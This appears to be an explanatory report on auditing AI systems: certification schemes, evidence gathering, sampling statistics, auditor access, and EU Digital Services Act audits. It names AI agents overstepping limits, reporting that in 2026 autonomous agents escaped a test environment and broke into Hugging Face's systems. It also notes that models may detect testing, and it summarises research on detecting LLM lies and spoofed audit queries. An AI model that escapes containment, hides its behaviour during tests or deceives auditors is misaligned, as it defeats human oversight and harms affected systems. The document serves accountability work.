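| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The organisation runs a conforming management system | Published in 2023; accredited certification available |
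| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nothing, unless someone turns it into criteria | There is no official pass | Published in 2023; voluntary guidance |
| European standards for the AI Act | High-risk systems and their providers' processes | Presumed compliance with the legal requirements the standard covers | Late; still in development in May 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | A named AI agent and the safeguards around it | The agent had the required safeguards and went through testing | In use since 2025; updated every quarter |
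| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls over its information systems | An accountant's opinion on those controls | In use; proposed new criteria open for comment until 15 January 2027 |

A company seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification first decides which of its departments and products its AI management system covers. It assesses the risks and impacts of its AI, then lists which of the standard's controls it applies and why it has left out the rest. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a required sign-off before release. The certifier's auditors read the company's documents to judge whether it is ready for the second stage, in which they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the policies. The company has to correct serious failures before it gets a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier does a shorter check at least once a year.

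When sampling, an auditor might pick the CV tool and ask for its impact assessment, its bias test and the record of who approved it. The auditor would not normally rerun the test. ICAEW does not consider ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, suitable on its own for an assurance report, and advises converting it into objectives specific to the company. The same presumably applies to ISO/IEC 42001, which has a similar structure.

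The certificates do have official backing that much of AI assurance lacks. American, Dutch and British bodies have accredited BSI, a British certifier, for ISO/IEC 42001, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for certifiers since 2025.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a framework that organises its advice on AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Many companies use it to plan their work, but it is guidance with no direct route to certification, as the security executive Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A vendor that calls itself "NIST compliant" is describing its own reading of the advice. An auditor could still use the framework by turning the relevant parts into specific criteria, which the audit report should then include.

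The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that will cover areas such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act, which gives these standards more legal value than anything else in the table. The presumption begins only when the European Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a certificate based on a draft doesn't provide it. Brown expects the work to take time and thinks some new or unusual claims will always need their own criteria. The certifier BSI already advertises conformity assessments for high-risk biometric systems.

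AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions such as issuing refunds or changing files. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 with more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Many of the controls address risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

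An audit firm collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC tests the agent. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, the auditor reviews code, settings and logs, and the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Fin, which sells a certified agent, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, and a company must have its agent retested at least every three months to keep it. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists bias, deception and high-risk advice among the subjects of these tests. KPMG has had one of its agents certified, and it names the legal-AI company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor among the other holders.

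Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC certificate is evidence about a particular agent. However, Zeltser notes that companies can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. The bias tests check for harmful outputs, so a certified recruitment agent could still recommend women at 75% of the rate for men. AIUC also writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because failures by certified agents would cost AIUC money.

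In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service provider's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. Large customers routinely ask software vendors for SOC 2 reports, but the reports don't cover the risks specific to agents. The partners call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), though "comprehensive" seems too strong given what AIUC-1 leaves out.

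The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives the January deadline for comments on the proposed criteria, and in November the AICPA began a separate consultation on how reports should describe the system under examination. KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. For now, a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor's SOC 2 report covers its AI at all.

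### Should auditors examine the management system or the product?

Brown argues that the most important questions about AI concern how particular systems behave, and that auditors should test claims about that behavior. Much of the market sells other services. For example, when PwC UK (2025) launched its "Assurance for AI" services, the new formal assurance covered companies' controls over AI, and the firm described its existing work testing and validating AI tools as a separate advisory service.

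One reason to audit the management system is that a sound process should catch problems in later versions of a model, which a vendor may update every few weeks. A test covers only the version the auditor saw. Auditors also know how to examine processes, and can do so without first settling what fairness means. And a company's test results are hard to trust if nobody there is responsible for getting them right. Lam and colleagues included governance in their criteria for this reason.

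The hospital group still can't tell from any of this whether the tool it is about to buy marks women down, because the vendor's process may require only that someone run a test, not that the tool reach a given result. Frequent updates are also a reason to test more often. AIUC-1's quarterly retests are an attempt to do that, though a tool can change a lot in three months.

Brown and Zeltser would both like companies to have both kinds of audit, so in practice they disagree about how to spend a limited budget. That should depend on the decision the audit is meant to inform. A hospital group choosing a tool learns more from a tested claim about that tool than from a certificate for the vendor's management practices. A bank that runs 300 models can't have them all tested, and would do better to audit how it manages them and then test the few that could do the most harm.

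### How scoping goes wrong

The most common danger is probably that readers mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then read as approval of the whole system. Desai runs an audit firm and would like buyers to be choosier about auditors, but the problem is real. The CV tool's vendor could pass an audit of its claim about nurses and truthfully put "independently audited for bias" on its home page, but a bank would still know nothing about the version it was buying.

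Some audit scopes are too vague to show what the auditor examined. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to put forward. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a report referring only to "the agent" probably won't match what the buyer uses. Similarly, if a company certifies the management system of its research department in one country, the certificate may not cover the product team that built the CV tool in another.

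An audit's scope can also leave out the step where the harm occurs. The vendor might have its model audited while the hospital group applies its own cut-off of 85, which far fewer women pass than a cut-off of 70. The vendor's report would be accurate even though the hospital group's shortlists were skewed. To avoid this, the parties could trace one applicant from CV to interview and note who makes each decision.

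The scope of an audit can also be too broad. An auditor asked whether a company "uses AI responsibly" will have to check a little of everything, and is likely to reach a conclusion too general for any customer to base a decision on.

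## How auditors gather and test evidence

Once the scope and criteria are settled, the auditor checks whether the system meets them, a stage auditors call fieldwork. *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) reports that most of BABL AI's audits take five to eight weeks from start to final report.

### The order of the work

The auditor begins with a risk assessment, working out where the company's claim is most likely to be wrong. The CV tool's vendor could have made a mistake when it exported the applicants' records, matched them with data on sex or removed duplicates. An error in dividing one number by another is less likely and easier to catch, so it deserves less time. The IAASB also requires the auditor to ask whether the company knows of any actual, suspected or alleged misstatement and what its internal auditors have found. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must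 do more than ask the responsible staff whether the safeguards behind the figures are in place.

The auditor then sends the company a list of the documents it needs. For the CV tool, these might include the history of model versions, the bias test and its code, the record of who approved each release, and complaints from applicants. In Lam and colleagues' approach, the auditor uses these documents to form a preliminary view on each criterion, then asks for more where there are gaps.

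Auditors benefit from asking for logs early. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), the British standard on evidence in financial audits, notes that companies may keep electronic records only for a set period, so the auditor may have to ask them to keep some for longer. If the vendor deletes its scoring logs after 90 days, an auditor who starts work on 1 July can't get the logs from the first three months of the year.

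Interviews work best once the auditor has read enough to ask about specific gaps. The auditor then uses samples of records and technical checks to test whether the documents and the staff's accounts are true. For example, Lam and colleagues suggest reading official communication logs or watching the company's staff rerun the bias calculation. The steps overlap in practice. If a manager says the vendor tests every update, but the logs contain an untested update from March, the auditor has to revise the risk assessment and plan more work.

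Throughout the audit, the auditor lists errors the company has not corrected, except clearly trivial ones, because several small errors can add up to a serious one. The company usually sees the draft findings before publication. Lam and colleagues would let the company point out factual errors and important omissions, but not bargain over the conclusion. Senior managers may also sign a statement, for instance that they have told the auditor about every weakness they know of. The IAASB treats such statements as necessary evidence, but not as a substitute for other evidence the auditor could reasonably expect to get.

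### The five standard procedures

Auditors have five standard ways of obtaining evidence, all inherited from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first audits of large online platforms under the Digital Services Act used the same five.

| Procedure | Example for the CV tool | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection: reading records, code or settings | Read the form approving version 4.2 for release | Good evidence that someone signed the form, weak evidence that they checked anything |
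| Observation: watching people do a task | Sit with a recruiter who is working through applications | Direct, but limited to that moment, and people may take more care when someone is watching |
| Inquiry: asking people questions | Ask a data scientist why the bias test left out some applicants | Weak alone, but useful for deciding where to look |
| Confirmation: getting a written answer directly from a third party | Ask the hospital group which version it used from January to June | Often strong, if the third party knows the answer and has no reason to mislead |
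| Re-performance: carrying out a procedure or safeguard independently | Rerun the bias test from the original records | Usually the strongest, but it repeats any flaw in the records or the test's design |

The accounting standards also list recalculation, which is checking the arithmetic, and analytical procedures, such as looking for implausible jumps in the selection rates.

The ratings in the table apply the FRC's general rules on reliability. Evidence from an independent outside source is usually better than evidence from inside the company, and what auditors observe directly is better than what they infer. Documents are more reliable than spoken answers, and originals are more reliable than copies. A screenshot of a bias dashboard is therefore fairly poor evidence. It would be better for the auditor to run the query that fills the dashboard, or watch someone run it.

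The FRC says that asking people questions is not normally enough on its own to show that a safeguard works or that there is no material error. But if a recruiter says "we never look at the rejected ones", that admission gives the auditor good reason to believe there is a problem. Different kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion are more convincing together than any single item, and when two sources conflict, the auditor has to find out why.

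### Questioning a system for regulatory risk

An auditor who asks "do you have human oversight?" will nearly always hear "yes". It is more productive to start with what the system does to people and work towards the law:

- What decision does the score affect, and who can lose out?
- Where do those people live, and which laws protect them?
- What does each law require in this case, and who in the company is responsible for it?
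- If the company broke the rule, how would it find out?
- When did that last happen, and can you show me the record?
- What can a rejected applicant do about a mistake?

The last of these appears in an audit method published by the EDPB (2024), the board of the EU's data-protection authorities. It also covers a system's wider social impact and whether end-users helped design it. An auditor who works only from the company's list of legal duties can easily miss these subjects, because the company may have left off a law it didn't know about.

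### An invented example: can a recruiter override the tool?

The hospital group, the people and the figures in this example are invented.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These rules will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027, but the hospital group wants to know now whether it is ready.

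"Able to override" could mean that the software has a working button or that somebody really reviews the tool's recommendations. The auditor therefore writes two criteria:

- **A:** A recruiter can reverse any recommendation before the applicant hears the result, and the reversal takes effect.
- **B:** A recruiter reviews every application that the tool recommends rejecting.

Lam and colleagues' criteria for New York's hiring law similarly separate policy from practice. One criterion requires the company to define the duties of the person accountable for bias, and another requires evidence that the person has carried them out.

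The control is a written policy at the hospital group. It requires a recruiter to open each application that scores below 70, read it, and click "agree" or "override". Anyone who overrides the tool must type a reason. The software records the recruiter's name, the time and the choice.

**The interviews.** The head of recruitment says that humans always make the final decision. The auditor then speaks to three recruiters separately and asks them:

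- Do you see the CV or the score first?
- How many applications do you have to get through in an hour?
- When did you last override the tool, and can you show me?
- Have you ever disagreed with it and clicked "agree" anyway?

None of the three recruiters can find an override to show the auditor. One explains that recruiters can agree with a click but must write a paragraph to override, and that managers track how many applications each recruiter completes.

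The auditor watches a database administrator export the full log for January to June 2026, then compares it with the separate system that receives applications. Both contain 1,700 applications with scores below 70, so nothing appears to be missing. Recruiters clicked "agree" to reject all 1,700. In 1,610 cases, they clicked within ten seconds of opening the application, and one recruiter agreed to 140 rejections in nine minutes.

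This looks bad, but it doesn't prove that the reviews failed. If the tool were very accurate, careful recruiters would rarely override it either.

**Re-performance.** The auditor first tests the override button in a copy of the software, reversing ten recommendations, and all ten reversals take effect. To repeat the review, the auditor picks 60 of the 1,700 applications at random and gives them, without the scores, to two experienced nursing recruiters from another hospital. They agree that 9 of the 60 applicants (15%) deserved an interview. Allowing for the small sample, this suggests that careful reviewers would have chosen between about 120 and 450 of the 1,700 for an interview.

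**The draft and the response.** The draft finding says that no recruiter reversed a recommendation. The hospital group objects and produces six emails in which recruiters asked a manager to interview someone the tool had rejected. The auditor confirms that all six interviews took place and corrects the finding:

> The group met criterion A, because the override function works, but did not meet criterion B. Its policy requires a recruiter to review every application that scores below 70, and there were 1,700 of these from January to June 2026. Recruiters accepted 1,610 recommendations within ten seconds. The log contains no overrides, although recruiters reversed six recommendations by email. Two outside recruiters who had not seen the scores would have interviewed 9 of 60 randomly chosen applicants. The group believes its reviews were adequate, but will show recruiters the CV before the score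 and recheck a sample of rejections each month.

An auditor who had read the policy and interviewed only the head of recruitment would probably have passed the group on both criteria. Reporting on the two criteria separately also helps because a lawyer could argue that Article 14 requires only the first.

### How many records to check

The FRC allows auditors to test every item, selected items or a sample. A computer can count overrides in 1,700 log entries as easily as in 60, so the auditor in the example checked every entry. Reading 1,700 CVs would have taken weeks, so the auditor read a random sample of them.

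Auditors also pick out items that look suspicious, such as the 140 rejections in nine minutes. This is a good way to find problems, but auditors can't generalize from the results to the rest of the records. If half of the suspicious decisions turn out to be wrong, it doesn't follow that half of all decisions are.

With a random sample, the auditor can draw a conclusion about all the records, and the calculation is simple when the sample contains no failures. Suppose the tool mishandles 5% of applications. The chance that one randomly chosen record is fine is 0.95, and the chance that *n* of them are all fine is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 records, this is about 0.049. If the true failure rate were 5% or higher, a sample of 59 would therefore contain no failures less than one time in 20. Auditors who find no failures in such a sample say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

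To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 records without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Dividing three by the number of failure-free records gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, which is about 0.3% for 1,000 records.

If one of 59 records fails, the auditor can say only that the failure rate is below about 8%. To allow for one failure and still support the 5% claim, the auditor should plan to test 93 records from the start. Adding records after a failure until the numbers look acceptable makes the stated confidence too high. The IAASB similarly cautions that if the criteria allow a 10% error rate and a test finds 9%, the auditor may need to do more work. If the test covered 100 records, for example, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

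These calculations assume that the auditor chose the records at random, that each was an independent draw, and that together they represent real use. Audits of AI systems often break these assumptions:

- **The list is incomplete.** If the software doesn't log applications that crash it, a random sample of the log will never include one. The auditor can check by starting from the applications received and looking for each one in the log.
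- **The tests resemble each other.** An auditor who writes one CV and makes 59 small changes to it has tested something much closer to one case than to 59. The same is true of running three CVs through a chatbot 20 times each. The repeats show how much its answers vary, but they don't cover more kinds of applicant.
- **Test conditions differ from real use.** Invented CVs may be tidier than real ones, and some AI models can tell when someone is testing them.
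- **The system changes.** A sample from January to June describes the versions that ran in those months. An update in July could make it irrelevant.

Even a perfectly drawn sample measures only the average failure rate. A tool that fails 4% of the time overall could fail on 40% of applicants with foreign qualifications, if they make up a tenth of the total. To make a claim about that group, the auditor needs 59 records from it with no failures.

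### What different kinds of access allow

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the company lets them see. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it responds. Its activations are the intermediate values it calculates while producing an answer.

| Access | Questions it can help answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading the answers | Does the tool score equally qualified men and women differently? | Why it does so, and whether customers get the same version |
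| Logs, settings and instructions from real use | Which version ran in March? Did anyone override it? | How the tool would handle cases that have not come up |
| Weights, activations and code | Does the code match its description? Are the reported answers genuine? | What recruiters do with the scores |
| Training data | Did the data leave out a group of applicants? | How the finished model behaves |
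| Documents and staff | Why did the vendor choose this design? Who knew about a problem? | Whether the accounts are true |

Specialists call query access "black-box" and full access to a model's internals "white-box". Brundage and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access for things such as training data, logs and internal documents. The meaning of "grey-box" varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities behind its answers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, instructions and records of actions held by a company that runs someone else's model. An audit contract should therefore list the items the auditor will receive rather than promise "grey-box access".

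Nobody has a complete view of an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, but that outside researchers and users often find behaviour that controlled tests miss. In the invented example, the hospital group has the override logs, but only the vendor has the model.

### The limits of querying from outside

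*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries test the actual model, whereas the same training data or method could produce many models that behave differently. Some commercial auditors seem to work with less access. BABL AI advertises a New York bias audit in which its auditors verify documents and need no connection to the client's software.

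Cen and Alur also accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Their example is Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might have noticed the effect on people's feeds, but an auditor who could see the ranking formula could have asked the company to justify the extra weight.

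In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what deeper access adds to an audit. They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's query limit, size and access to the internals of the audited model.

One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions, using 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest automated auditors, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the gap itself ranges from 0 to 1. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs. An auditor comparing the CV tool's selection rates for men and women should probably ask for more applicants' records before asking for the weights.

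But when a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input, an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Seeing the raw scores and all the internal layers improved detection by about 0.2 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, but that holds only if the developer passes on the real answers. An auditor without access to the internals can reduce the risk by sending some queries through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the results.

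Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). But the best-equipped auditors' scores fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, so access to the internals doesn't provide a general lie detector. The classifiers in the other two tasks had only five inputs each, and all three audits were simulations. The exact figures won't apply to a commercial hiring tool, but the right kind of access will probably still depend on the question.

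### Protecting secrets while giving access

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an auditor could leak trade secrets, pass what they learned to a competitor they also audit, or expose ways around a model's safeguards. They think companies can manage most of these risks with methods already common in other industries.

The simplest safeguards for confidential information are legal, such as a non-disclosure agreement and an engagement letter that sets out who may see what. A company can also give auditors accounts that expire automatically, limit each person to the files their task requires, and record everything they open. It can keep very sensitive documents in a review room on its premises.

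A company can build an interface that lets auditors run certain analyses of a model's internals without being able to copy its weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, go further by letting auditors test a model or dataset they cannot see. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, these privacy tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to run before companies can rely on them at scale.

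Auditors also need enough time to use their access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of the most advanced models sometimes get less than a week before release and sometimes more than 20 working days. A short deadline may leave no time to investigate a strange result or repeat a test that went wrong.

Confidentiality terms can also weaken an investigation. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

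The IAASB's standard ISAE 3000 requires an auditor to turn down an engagement if the client's restrictions would leave the auditor unable to reach a conclusion, unless the law compels the auditor to take it.

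## Checking a company's tests versus running new ones

Even with good access to a system, an auditor needs a measurement to base a conclusion on. The auditor can use someone else's measurement, which is called attestation, or make one, which is called a direct engagement.

Suppose the vendor of the CV tool reports that it recommended women for interview at 83% of the rate for men. In an attestation engagement, the auditor would check the applicants' records, the code and the arithmetic, then give an opinion on whether 83% is correct. In a direct engagement, the auditor would choose the applicants, run their CVs through the tool, and report the resulting figure.

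| | Attestation engagement | Direct engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test | The company, or a firm it hires | The auditor |
| Who runs it | The company, or a firm it hires | The auditor, sometimes on the company's computers |
| What the auditor signs | An opinion on the company's reported result | The auditor's own result and a conclusion about it |
| Access needed | The test's data, code and records, and the staff who ran it | The working system, or raw data from its use |
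| Skill needed | Judging evidence, and enough statistics to spot a bad test | Designing and running experiments as well |
| Time and money | Usually less, because the company has already paid for the test | Usually more, because the auditor has to build the test |
| Errors it can miss | Problems the company never tested for, and flaws in its test design | Problems outside the auditor's tests, and the auditor's own mistakes |

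The vendor's review of the draft findings matters more in a direct engagement than in an attestation engagement. Both the vendor's data scientists and the auditor examine the test results in an attestation engagement, but in a direct engagement, an auditor who runs the tool with the wrong settings may publish a wrong figure without anyone noticing.

The two forms often overlap, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who decided what to test. An auditor checking the 83% figure might rerun part of the vendor's test by rescoring 200 of the same CVs. This is still attestation, because the auditor is giving an opinion on the vendor's figure. If the auditor then writes 300 new CVs with foreign qualifications because the vendor's test had hardly any, that part of the work is a direct test.

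### The audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced dozens of public audit reports that show how auditors work when a law leaves the method to them. Each year, Article 37 requires the auditor to say whether the company complied with each duty that applies to it, from answering users' complaints promptly to explaining how it recommends posts. In the first round, Wikipedia had 77 such duties and Apple's App Store had 81. The auditor can reach a positive, positive with comments or negative conclusion, or decline to give one. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

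Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first reports in late 2024. The large accountancy firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found that all the auditors except those of Wikipedia and X followed ISAE 3000.

These audits combine both forms. The auditor must reach its own verdict on compliance, as in a direct engagement, but much of what it examines is the platform's own work. Each platform assesses the risks its service creates, publishes figures on the content it removes, and tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses. Zornetta found that auditors relied mainly on "substantive testing", which means examining samples and outcomes rather than the safeguards meant to produce them. For the published figures, this generally meant comparing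 a sample with the platform's internal data rather than running new tests of the platform. Zornetta saw little evidence of independent testing beyond what the platforms supplied.

Checking the platforms' figures was still worthwhile. The auditors found material inaccuracies in what nearly all the platforms had disclosed about their content moderation, and an outsider without the internal records would have struggled to find most of them.

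The method worked less well for finding out what happened to people outside the company. FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that the company gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The European Commission had reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary findings. The auditor could have tested this directly by having several researchers apply for access and recording how X responded.

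*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives a similar example from Facebook. The law requires platforms to send a receipt to anyone who reports illegal content. EY inspected one submission and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt automatically, which shows that the system can send receipts but not how often it fails to. Holznagel would have preferred something closer to the evaluation of an earlier German law on online content, in which testers sent platforms many reports and watched how they responded.

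### How auditors examined four social media platforms

Solarova and colleagues, whose list of audit procedures appeared in the previous section, compared how the auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok handled three sets of rules for algorithms in their first-round reports. Users must have some control over recommendations, including an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Platforms must not show ads based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. They also must not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation.

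Two of the researchers read all four reports, about 180 pages. For each platform and set of rules, the team recorded the auditor's methods, evidence, stated limitations and conclusion in a grid of 12 cells. They took their initial categories from the law and added others as they read, such as how the auditors interpreted vague legal terms. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Rule | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
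|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that users could easily find and change the settings | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| No profiled ads for minors | Reported validating "with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube separates minors from adults | Accepted users' stated age as "reasonable certainty" | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
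| No ads targeted using sensitive data | Checked that advertisers could choose only permitted targeting options | Noted who was responsible for campaign data under the contract | Tested whether the system blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

EY gave no method or accuracy figures for its claim about YouTube, so a reader can't tell whether YouTube mistakes 1% of children for adults or 30%. Facebook and Instagram avoided part of the problem by showing no ads to users they identified as minors. That protects a 13-year-old who gives her real age, but not one who claims to be 19. An auditor who accepts the stated age as certain has no reason to look for the second girl.

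The checks on sensitive data have a similar weakness. Solarova and colleagues point out that auditors checked the advertising system's explicit rules rather than who saw the ads. An advertiser may be unable to select "people with diabetes" or use the word "diabetes" in an ad, but the algorithm might still learn to show the ad to people who watch videos about blood sugar.

The researchers were also troubled by how the conclusions differed. KPMG admitted that it couldn't assess every change to TikTok's recommender during the audit period, and TikTok got the less favourable conclusion. EY reached favourable conclusions on the other platforms, although its evidence also had gaps. A platform could therefore do better with an auditor that writes less about the limits of its work. However, KPMG audited only one of the four platforms, so the study can't show whether the difference came from the auditor's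 caution or from TikTok's actual compliance. Whether TikTok's result was "negative", as Solarova and colleagues call it, also depends on how the findings are classified. Zornetta counted no outright findings of non-compliance for TikTok, but 11 of partial compliance.

The study has other limits. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain some of the missing figures. They could examine only what the auditors wrote, and thought the auditors' confidentiality agreements might make interviews impossible. They also favour a different kind of audit, which may have made them quicker to notice technical gaps. But users and most researchers have only the public versions, and based on those, the criticism of the unsupported accuracy claim is hard to dispute.

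DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let influencers label paid content and found much the same inconsistency. The auditors judged all eight compliant, even though they seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

### How many items the auditors tested

Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, examined how the first-round auditors chose their samples. EY explained its approach most clearly. It gave the example of testing 25 items when there were more than 250, and 10%, with a minimum of five, when there were fewer. If a sample of 25 contained an exception, EY tested at least 15 more.

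An auditor who checks 25 random items and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 11%, by the arithmetic in the previous section. This may be enough for an automatic safeguard that runs the same code every time, but it is much weaker evidence about decisions that vary with the language, the moderator or the type of post. Instagram reported more than 58 million moderation actions in three of its transparency reports. If 10% of them had been wrong, there would have been more than 5.8 million mistakes, and a random sample of 25 would still have had about a 7% chance of containing none.

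The other large firms disclosed less. KPMG said it sampled at random and took larger samples where the risk was higher. Deloitte used both statistical and non-statistical sampling, and referred to mathematical models without naming them. One of its tests, at the online fashion shop Zalando, covered 16 notices.

Sekwenz and colleagues want auditors to design a separate sample for each risk. For election disinformation, that could mean drawing posts from the weeks before a vote, in each country and language, and having at least two people classify every post. They also warn that when an auditor draws the sample affects what it can show. An auditor who samples posts that are still online can find what the moderators missed, but not what they wrongly removed.

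Some checks don't require a sample. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) added up the categories of removed content in Instagram's transparency reports. In the first report, the categories summed to about 4.9 million, but the stated total was 76.3 million. The total included unspecified "other violations", and the report had no separate line for spam, so the gap is not necessarily an error. Still, readers could not tell what most of the removals were for, and an auditor with access to the records could have asked. According to Zornetta, few auditors systematically compared the platforms' transparency reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

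### The auditors' side

The auditors had some good reasons for working as they did. Brown explained that most of the audit criteria concerned procedures, and that technical criteria for the algorithms hardly existed. The law doesn't define how many recommendations must change before a user has real control, or how accurate an age check must be. Solarova and colleagues accept that researchers have no agreed measure of when a platform is profiling someone. The Commission requires reasonable assurance, but Zornetta found few precedents for giving it on anything so complex and qualitative.

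Most auditors responded by checking procedures. Albert found that, for the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, they mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They rarely questioned whether the platform had identified the right risks.

Holznagel thinks the auditors were too cautious. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where they existed. For example, Facebook defined handling a complaint "without undue delay" as handling it within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel thinks this leaves the auditor testing whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. Auditors who interpreted the law themselves would reach different readings, but Holznagel sees that as an advantage while the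 law's meaning is unsettled.

An example is the option to see recommendations without profiling. Campaigners complained that this option did not stay selected on Facebook and Instagram. EY didn't mention the problem. An auditor who thinks the option only has to exist will pass the platform, while one who thinks users must be able to choose effectively may not.

EY also stated in its YouTube report that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other reports. The Commission's detailed audit rules require tests of algorithms only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance, but they don't prevent an auditor from testing them anyway. Holznagel argues that whistleblowers, journalists and researchers had given plenty of reasons for doubt.

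The firms also declined to give conclusions on many duties that the Commission was already investigating, saying the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. EY did this for 14 provisions at Facebook. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. FTI did give conclusions on X, some of them negative, while an investigation was open.

Without technical criteria, an auditor has good reason not to declare that an age check is accurate enough. The auditor should still report the accuracy figure, since that doesn't require deciding what the threshold should be, and others can debate that.

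### Testing with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding what they call algorithmic auditing, in which software imitates ordinary users. The auditor starts with a question and creates accounts, which researchers call sockpuppets, with suitable ages, locations and interests. The software uses these accounts to watch videos, search and scroll, and records what the platform shows them. The auditor counts how often the suspected problem occurs.

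This approach can show when a platform's statements about its own algorithm are wrong. The paper cites a study of TikTok's explanations for why it recommends particular videos. For accounts that had never posted a comment, TikTok explained 34% of the videos with "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who relied on those explanations to learn how the recommender worked would have been misled.

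The paper's worked example asks whether a platform profiles minors for advertising:

1. The auditor creates one set of accounts aged 14 to 17 and another aged 18 to 25. The two sets are otherwise alike, with the same mix of genders, EU countries and interests, such as beauty, gaming and fitness.
2. Each account builds up a history by searching for and watching videos on its topic.
3. For 20 days, each account uses the platform for up to an hour a day.
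4. The auditor counts the ads that match each account's topic. If the minors don't see significantly fewer of them than the adults, in the statistical sense, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

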